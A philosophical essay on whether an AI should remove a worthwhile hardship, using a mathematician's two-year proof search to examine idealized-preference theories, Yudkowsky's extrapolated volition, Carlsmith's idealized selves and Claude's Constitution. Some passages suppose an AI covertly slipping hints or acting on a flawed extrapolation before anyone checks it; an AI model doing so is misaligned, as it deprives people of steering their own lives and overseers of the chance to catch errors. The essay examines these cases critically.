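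Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's proposal to reduce the problem by counting only what people want for its own sake. If Ana finds the proof and is disappointed, that suggests she never wanted it for its own sake. But disappointment can't reveal a mistake that a person never discovers. The monk may be content all his life, and so may someone whom a cult has kept from learning about the world.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

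A theory without an adviser still has to compare lives. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers people whose preferences depend on which life they lead. In one example, a philosopher must choose between a post at Oxford and becoming a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life they end up in. More information doesn't always remove the conflict. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may favour being married while knowing that they would stop favouring it once married.

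To solve this, Bykvist proposes asking each possible self only how much it favours its own life, and then comparing the answers. One of his examples, adapted to Ana, shows how radical this is. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she is against it, and zero that she is indifferent.

| | Attitude to the life with the search | Attitude to the life with the gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
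| Ana after finding the proof | 0 | −2 |
| Ana after being given it | 8 | 6 |

Both Anas prefer the life with the search. But Bykvist compares only how each Ana rates her own life, which is 0 with the search and 6 with the gift, so the life with the gift is better for her. This verdict seems less perverse given what lies behind the Anas' answers. The Ana who searched feels nothing about her life, perhaps because the search exhausted her. The other Ana likes her own life and admires a search she never had to go through.

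Of all the alternatives, this one avoids the original objection most directly, because no self has to appreciate a life it hasn't led. The monk can judge his life without knowing about any other, and Ana can judge hers without having the proof at the start.

The theory does need a common scale for the preferences of different selves. Bykvist observes that people make such comparisons all the time, such as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers its life to something it is indifferent to. That seems workable for two Anas with similar temperaments. It is less convincing for a monk and the gardener he might have become, unless one likes his life and the other doesn't. Then they can be compared without a precise measurement.

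Bykvist also makes two simplifying assumptions. He assumes that a person's attitude to her life stays the same throughout, but Ana's might be very negative in the eighteenth month and very positive after she succeeds. He also counts only attitudes that are rational and autonomous. If a rational and autonomous attitude requires knowing about the alternatives, the monk must lose his innocence before his attitude counts. If it doesn't, a contented cult member's life may score extremely well.

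*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) is harsher on theories based on people's attitudes to their lives as a whole. It argues that these are the only theories on which individuals really decide what makes their lives go well, but that the theories are still implausible.

Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, makes a weaker demand, a condition on goods within a life rather than a complete theory. For something to be good in itself for a person now, she must respond positively to it now or have a continuing attachment to it. Hawkins's example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, finds it draining and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for her. Ana in her eighteenth month is different, because she can hate the week she is having and still value the work.

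Hawkins doesn't require people to feel drawn to a good before they have it, so gardening could turn out to be good for the monk even though nothing attracts him to it now. But one version of her condition requires that a person who is unaware of something good for her would have responded positively had she been aware of it. This is a problem for innocence, since a monk who became aware of his innocence might already have started to lose it. The condition therefore risks repeating the conditional fallacy, because supposing him aware removes the good being tested.

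### What a person values

Tiberius bases well-being on values, which are more stable than most desires. On her account, to value something is to have a pattern of emotions and motives directed at it and to regard it as relevant to how one's life is going. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it and is disappointed to miss the child's ballet recital. A person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotionally, can be realized together and seem to her to make her life go well. The ideal is a life in which she succeeds by these standards over time, so the theory does not need a judge who knows everything.

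If Ana values working things out for herself, only the search can fulfil that value, not the gift. She also has to actually succeed, so a proof with an undiscovered fatal error would not fulfil her value, although it could get full credit in Campbell's satisfaction ranking. Surprises count too, since most people value enjoyment.

Tiberius doesn't take people's values entirely as they are. She describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment but has devoted herself to writing novels, which she has no talent for. A friend could look for another way for Jane to fulfil the same values. If Ana had no chance of finding her proof, Tiberius's theory could support switching to a different problem, but it would not imply that discovery doesn't matter to Ana.

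It is harder to say how the theory should treat innocence. The monk can value devotion and fulfil that value. He can't easily plan his life around not knowing about other lives, so innocence is probably not among his values, though it could help him fulfil them by keeping distractions away. To decide whether he would do better with a gardener's values, we would have to compare his total fulfilment under each set of values, and Tiberius accepts that such totals are too coarse for a fine ranking. She also accepts that a benefactor may sometimes have to override harmful values, as with someone who has joined a cult. That is reasonable, but the benefactor then has to judge whether unfamiliar values are harmful or merely strange.

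### Goods that don't depend on anyone's attitude

Objective theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not anyone would want them. Tiberius mentions friendship, knowledge and pleasure as typical examples. If achievement is another, as Bradford's account of difficulty would suggest, Ana's search can be good for her regardless of what her adviser feels, and a jaded adviser would be wrong to dismiss it. Suspense and surprise can count as pleasures, so an objective theory doesn't need to list every good that depends on ignorance separately.

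Innocence is unlikely to count as a good on an objective-list theory, because most lists include knowledge and few include ignorance. The monk's devotion and peace of mind may still make his life a good one, but his ignorance of other lives would usually count against it. Someone who thinks innocence is valuable in itself could add it to the list, but would then have to explain why it is good for an adult who could easily understand more.

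Objective theories face a familiar objection, that they can count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. Suppose another mathematician, as able as Ana, takes no pleasure in research and doesn't care who finds the theorem. A theory that gives achievement enough weight could imply that she too would be better off struggling for two years. Tiberius sees a trade-off. The more a theory relies on a person's actual psychology, the less her well-being looks like something of real value, and the more it relies on objective standards, the less clear it is why she should care.

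Some theories combine the two by requiring that a good life be both worthwhile and welcome to the person who leads it. They can therefore imply that Ana's search is good for her and that the other mathematician's wouldn't be. But as Bykvist notes, some use preferences to break ties between equally worthwhile lives. If Ana's two lives are equally worthwhile, such a theory still needs a rule for which of her preferences should break the tie.

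An objective theory also needs a way to compare the value of finding the proof with that of two years of other work, which a list containing achievement and knowledge doesn't provide. One way to compare them is the test that Sobel traces to John Stuart Mill, which relies on the preferences of people fully acquainted with both options. Nobody can both find a particular proof and be given it without forgetting one of the experiences. But most mathematicians have found some proofs and read many others, so their preferences are decent evidence even if none of them knows exactly what Ana's search would be like.

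## An AI that consults idealized preferences before leaving a hardship in place

An AI that could prove Ana's theorem overnight would need a way to decide whether to tell her. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI consult what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they are predictable and broadly agree.

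Yudkowsky's opening example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B. Someone who wants to help could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky also lists letting Fred make his own mistake, so that he learns to take more care over future boxes. But the mistake is useful to Fred only as training, whereas Ana may want the search for its own sake.

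### Running a person's decisions again with better information

In a comment on the post crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky explains why he wants a procedure that a computer could at least approximate. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless until someone defines a good move in terms the program can calculate. For human wishes, he suggests roughly the following.

1. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the person mistakes bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it.
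2. The AI separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe about the world.
3. It replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own, which are more accurate.
4. It runs the model again. The modelled person still values water but now knows what is in the glass, and leaves it alone.

Yudkowsky classes this as an example of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which programmers give an AI a way to work out what people value instead of a list of values. He admits that real human decisions are messy and that it would be hard to get coherent advice from a model of them.

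At step 3, the AI could overlook goods that depend on ignorance. The modelled Ana has all the AI's beliefs, so she already has the proof. Asked what she would do this morning, she would say that she'd write it up and start on something else. This is the conditional fallacy again, and here the AI could act on it. As on the advice model, the repair is to ask the modelled Ana to rank possible futures for the real Ana, including one in which the real Ana doesn't have the proof until she finds it.

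Step 2 could go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Ana may have spent two years on a theorem because she wants to find the proof, but her work is equally consistent with her just wanting the theorem and knowing no quicker way to get it. If the AI assumes the second explanation, it will treat her search, like Fred's request for box A, as a result of missing information. The best evidence would come from occasions when she could have taken a shortcut. Perhaps she once covered up a published solution so that she could work on the problem herself. But for many hardships there are no such occasions, because nobody has ever been able to remove them, so an AI would have the least evidence about the hardships it was the first to be able to abolish.

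Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish an idealized agent, defined by its perfections, from an extrapolated agent, the person as they would be after certain changes or experiences. Extrapolating Ana would be slower than replacing her beliefs with the AI's, but it might lose less. An extrapolated Ana could spend two simulated years finding the proof and would then remember doing so. Replacing her beliefs would skip those years, which contain most of what the AI needs to evaluate.

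These problems are less serious on the evidential reading, because the designers can compare the output with what Ana says and with what other mathematicians prefer, and treat a large discrepancy as a fault in the program. But this safeguard only works if someone makes the comparison before the AI acts. Muehlhauser and crazy88 cite Tarleton's description of the plan as extrapolating people's volition once and then acting on it. An AI that did this could reveal many proofs before anyone noticed the fault.

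### When to distrust the extrapolation

As a caution, Yudkowsky's proposal includes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when they would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. He would find a wish at a long distance incomprehensible.

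As these measures increase, the AI should lose confidence in "do this" much faster than in "don't". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same logic, if those distant selves valued struggle for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not create new struggles for people but should hesitate to remove existing ones.

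This seems a sensible rule for a world that is tolerable as it stands. It helps less with a single hardship, because people can phrase either choice as a warning. One future Ana might call out "Don't give her the proof!" and another "Don't let her waste another year!" The rule favours whatever the AI counts as leaving things alone. Yudkowsky also says that if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Ana could probably put up with such a delay, but someone in severe pain would suffer for as long as it lasted.

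### Help that leaves people something to do

Yudkowsky returned to difficulty in a series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he worries about help so strong that a person's own choices no longer affect the outcome, and help so reliable that people stop trying. He illustrates the first worry with a powerful AI that ensures you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have done nearly all the work yourself. But if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you a million whatever you do.

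| The AI's policy | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives far more help but leaves more of the outcome up to you. Yudkowsky imagines a critic complaining that this makes a person's good depend on how the AI reaches its decisions and not just on what it does. He accepts this, because people sometimes care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself.

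An AI could leave Ana's search in place and still spoil part of it. Suppose the AI keeps quiet because it predicts that she will succeed by March, but would have slipped her a hint if it had predicted that she wouldn't. Ana works just as hard and makes the discovery herself. But she would have had the proof by March either way, so her success is a much weaker test of what she can do. An ideal adviser would therefore have to judge the AI's whole policy, including what it would have done if it had expected her to fail.

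Yudkowsky rejects concealing such help, because people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He suggests giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough that they can plan around them without hoping for exceptions, as aeroplane designers do with gravity. He got the idea from courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law. With rules like these, no adviser would have to rule on Ana's search in particular. But whoever chose the rules would still have to decide how hard life should be in general, and could undervalue struggle then.

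*31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's summary of the series, offers advice for imagining a world where people would want to live. He recommends clearing away low-quality drudgery to make room for high-quality challenge. Mistakes should still hurt, but in proportion, so that someone might get a blister from a hot stove but not spend a lifetime in a wheelchair after two seconds' inattention. He also thinks that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out is not always kind, and that having a way around a challenge can make the challenge feel less real even to someone who never uses it. If he is right, merely letting Ana know that the AI has her proof would do some harm.

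He adds that people should look forward to improvements in their lives without knowing exactly what they will be, so that the improvements come as pleasant surprises. This is attractive for gifts and discoveries but much less so for choices that can't be undone, and surprises seem riskier when people have to plan around them. Someone choosing a career, for example, wants to know where it leads, and won't be pleased to find out ten years later that another would have suited them better.

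These essays mostly rely on intuition, so they are modest evidence about what is good for people, but they show that some people start with a strong wish not to be helped too much. That wish isn't a factual mistake like Fred's, so giving the modelled person better information should not remove it. Making that person much faster and cleverer might, because they would find few of today's challenges difficult.

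### Advisers that have changed too much

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes the view that things are valuable relative to a person because an idealized version of that person would value them. This is the constitutive reading, applied to value in general. He suspects that a fully informed version of himself would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this "galaxy Joe" showing him an ideal world full of tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it would be a ridiculous mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he wonders whether there is an answer.

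Two of his smaller examples bear more directly on struggle. In one, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, and it is unclear whether an altruist's idealized self should read it. In the other, people who spend time in bliss-inducing machines regularly come to think that nothing else in life is as good. An adviser who has to know what every life is like would have to try the machine, and might then advise Ana to give up mathematics for it. This supports premise 5 in a different way, since the adviser might remember discovery perfectly well and still undervalue it because of another experience it needed to be fully informed.

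Carlsmith puts more trust in a humbler adviser, a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and replay events with changes, but is not much cleverer than he is and hasn't proved all the theorems. Ana's ghost could look ahead and see whether her approach works. If it chose not to read the finished proof, it could still find the problem hard, so it would be much better able than galaxy Ana to see why she wants to solve it herself.

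Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their idealized selves as advisers but need not accept any of them as the final authority. An AI can act on what all the plausible idealized selves agree on. He thinks none of his own would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks, and presumably none of Ana's would want her to retype a lost bibliography. When they disagree, he thinks the person may have to choose, and that choosing creates the answer. If Ana's idealized selves disagree about her search, an AI can't discover her idealized verdict, because there isn't one until she chooses.

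In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, agrees that an idealized self's judgment doesn't work as a definition of the good, but he finds it a useful heuristic. He suggests idealizing in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. The early steps look safe for Ana. If she were well rested and had read about other mathematicians' long searches, she would know more but still lack the proof. But if each step made discovery seem 5% less valuable than the step before, no single change would alarm anyone, yet after twenty steps the adviser would give discovery only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of its original weight.

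### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic already uses a mild form of idealization in training its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and is used in that training. Carlsmith is the philosopher who doubts that idealized selves have final authority. The document's test for how much people should depend on Claude is whether they "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on it. Someone who asks for code might not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

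This test largely avoids the objection to the all-knowing adviser, because reflection requires far less than full information. When a student reflects on whether she wants Claude to do her homework, reflecting doesn't give her the answers or spare her the work of finding them.

It is hard to tell what a particular person would endorse. A beginner who pastes in a broken program may need it working by five o'clock or may want to understand what went wrong, and she may not say which. Supplying the answer is a reasonable default for most code, but it would be a bad one for Ana if she asked for the proof one evening in her eighteenth month and regretted it the next morning. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more often than necessary. Asking Ana one question would be a small interruption compared with two years of work.

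Anthropic also wants Claude to serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. To do this, Claude can draw on accumulated human wisdom, such as the common view that supporting someone's growth shows real care. In practice, this is closer to Mill's test, which relies on people who have experienced both options, than to asking an ideal adviser.

### Misjudging the hardship and mispredicting the judge

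Suppose an AI relies on its prediction of what a fully informed Ana would want for the real Ana. The informed Ana might misjudge what the search is worth. The AI might also mispredict the informed Ana, for example because it learned from people who are bad at imagining not knowing things. Better data and more computing power should reduce the AI's prediction error, but if the informed Ana is wrong, the AI would only reproduce her mistake more accurately.

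Engineers can partly test the AI's predictions. The AI could predict what Ana will want once she learns some fact, and someone could then tell her the fact and check whether the prediction was right. Success would show that the AI is good at predicting the effects of small changes in what she knows. Nobody can check its predictions about a fully informed Ana this way, because she doesn't exist. Even a perfect record of prediction would not show that Ana's informed wishes were good for her.

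Some invented numbers show how a biased adviser would go wrong. Suppose a difficulty is worth *V* to a person and its burden in time and distress is 10, so it is better to leave it in place only if *V* is above 10. One adviser judges the burden correctly but counts only half of *V*. Another judges *V* correctly but counts only 60% of the burden, perhaps because it knows that everything ends well.

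| *V* | Better choice | Adviser who credits half of *V* | Adviser who credits 60% of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Remove | Removes (2 against 10) | Removes (4 against 6) |
| 8 | Remove | Removes (4 against 10) | Leaves, wrongly (8 against 6) |
| 15 | Leave | Removes, wrongly (7.5 against 10) | Leaves (15 against 6) |
| 25 | Leave | Leaves (12.5 against 10) | Leaves (25 against 6) |

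The adviser who undervalues the difficulty wrongly removes it when *V* is between 10 and 20, and the adviser who underrates the cost wrongly leaves the difficulty in place when *V* is between 6 and 10. Both are right about difficulties that are nearly worthless or extremely valuable.

Which adviser does more harm depends on the difficulties people face. If *V* is spread evenly from 0 to 30, the first adviser is wrong a third of the time and loses an average of 5 when wrong, or about 1.7 per difficulty, while the second loses less than 0.3. If life is mostly drudgery and *V* is spread evenly from 0 to 12, the first loses about 0.2 per difficulty and the second about 0.7. Someone who worries only that an AI will abolish worthwhile struggles is assuming that many of people's struggles are worthwhile.

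If the AI knows that the first adviser always credits exactly half of *V*, it can double the figure and make no mistakes. If it knows only that the fraction is constant, a credited value of 7 could mean that *V* is 7 or 14. It could work out the fraction from one reliable case in which someone knew the true value.

A fraction that varies is much harder to correct for. Suppose it ranges from 25% to 75%, with an average of half. The adviser might credit a difficulty worth 16 with only 4, which doubles to 8, so the AI would wrongly remove it. The adviser might also credit a difficulty worth 8 with 6, which doubles to 12, so the AI would wrongly leave it. Whenever the credited value is between 2.5 and 7.5, the true value could be above or below 10, and the AI can't determine which from the adviser's figure alone. Doubling may still give the right average across many similar difficulties, which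 is useful for setting a general rule but not for deciding Ana's case.

The two errors can also offset each other, so that neither is noticed. Suppose Ana's search is worth 15, her idealized self values it at 7.5, and the AI mistakenly predicts that she will value it at 12. The AI correctly leaves the search alone. If engineers then fix the prediction, the AI will rely on the 7.5 and take the search away. Predicting a biased judge more accurately can therefore make the outcome worse, so it is important to have some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge.

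### Asking people and running trials

People living through the difficulty are one source of such evidence. Ana, in her eighteenth month, knows how being stuck feels, without hindsight to distort it, but she doesn't know how the search will end. Her answer is therefore probably a good guide to how hard the struggle is, but a poor guide to *V*. An AI would do better to ask her every few weeks than once on a bad day, and to include people who gave up, since those still searching are the ones who could stand it.

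The wording of the question also matters, because if the AI asks "Would you like the proof?", she learns that one is available. The AI could instead ask "How is the work going, and are you glad to be doing it?" That reveals nothing about the proof, but the AI then has to guess what she would say to an offer.

A trial can show what a person is like without a hardship, which someone still going through it can't report. An AI could take over someone's cooking for a month, then hand it back and ask which month was better. This works well for repeated effort, provided the person hasn't lost the skill or habit in the meantime, but not for hardships that depend on not knowing something. If Ana is searching for a proof and the AI shows it to her, she can no longer find it herself, so the only reversible trial is to let her search a while longer.

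This is a reason to wait even when the AI's best guess is that it should remove the difficulty. Using the same scale, suppose *V* is equally likely to be 2 or 16, which gives an average of 9. Removing the difficulty now yields 0, and leaving it in place permanently yields −1 on average. Now suppose a trial period lowers the total by 1 but reveals which value is correct. The AI can then remove the difficulty if *V* is 2, for a gain of 0, or leave it if *V* is 16, for a gain of 6. The average is 3, or 2 after subtracting 1 for the trial. Waiting is less attractive if the trial is painful or reveals little. For Ana it might reveal little, because so much of the value comes on the day she finds the proof.

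In a trial with many mathematicians, some who had agreed in advance could receive the solutions to their problems while others kept working. Researchers could follow both groups for years and learn how many searches failed, how people felt from month to month, and what each group did next. Each person would still have lived only one of the two lives, but the results would give an AI some cases against which to check its predictions of what an ideal adviser would say.

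Neither method is much use for innocence, because the question alone could end the monk's, and a trial month as a gardener certainly would.
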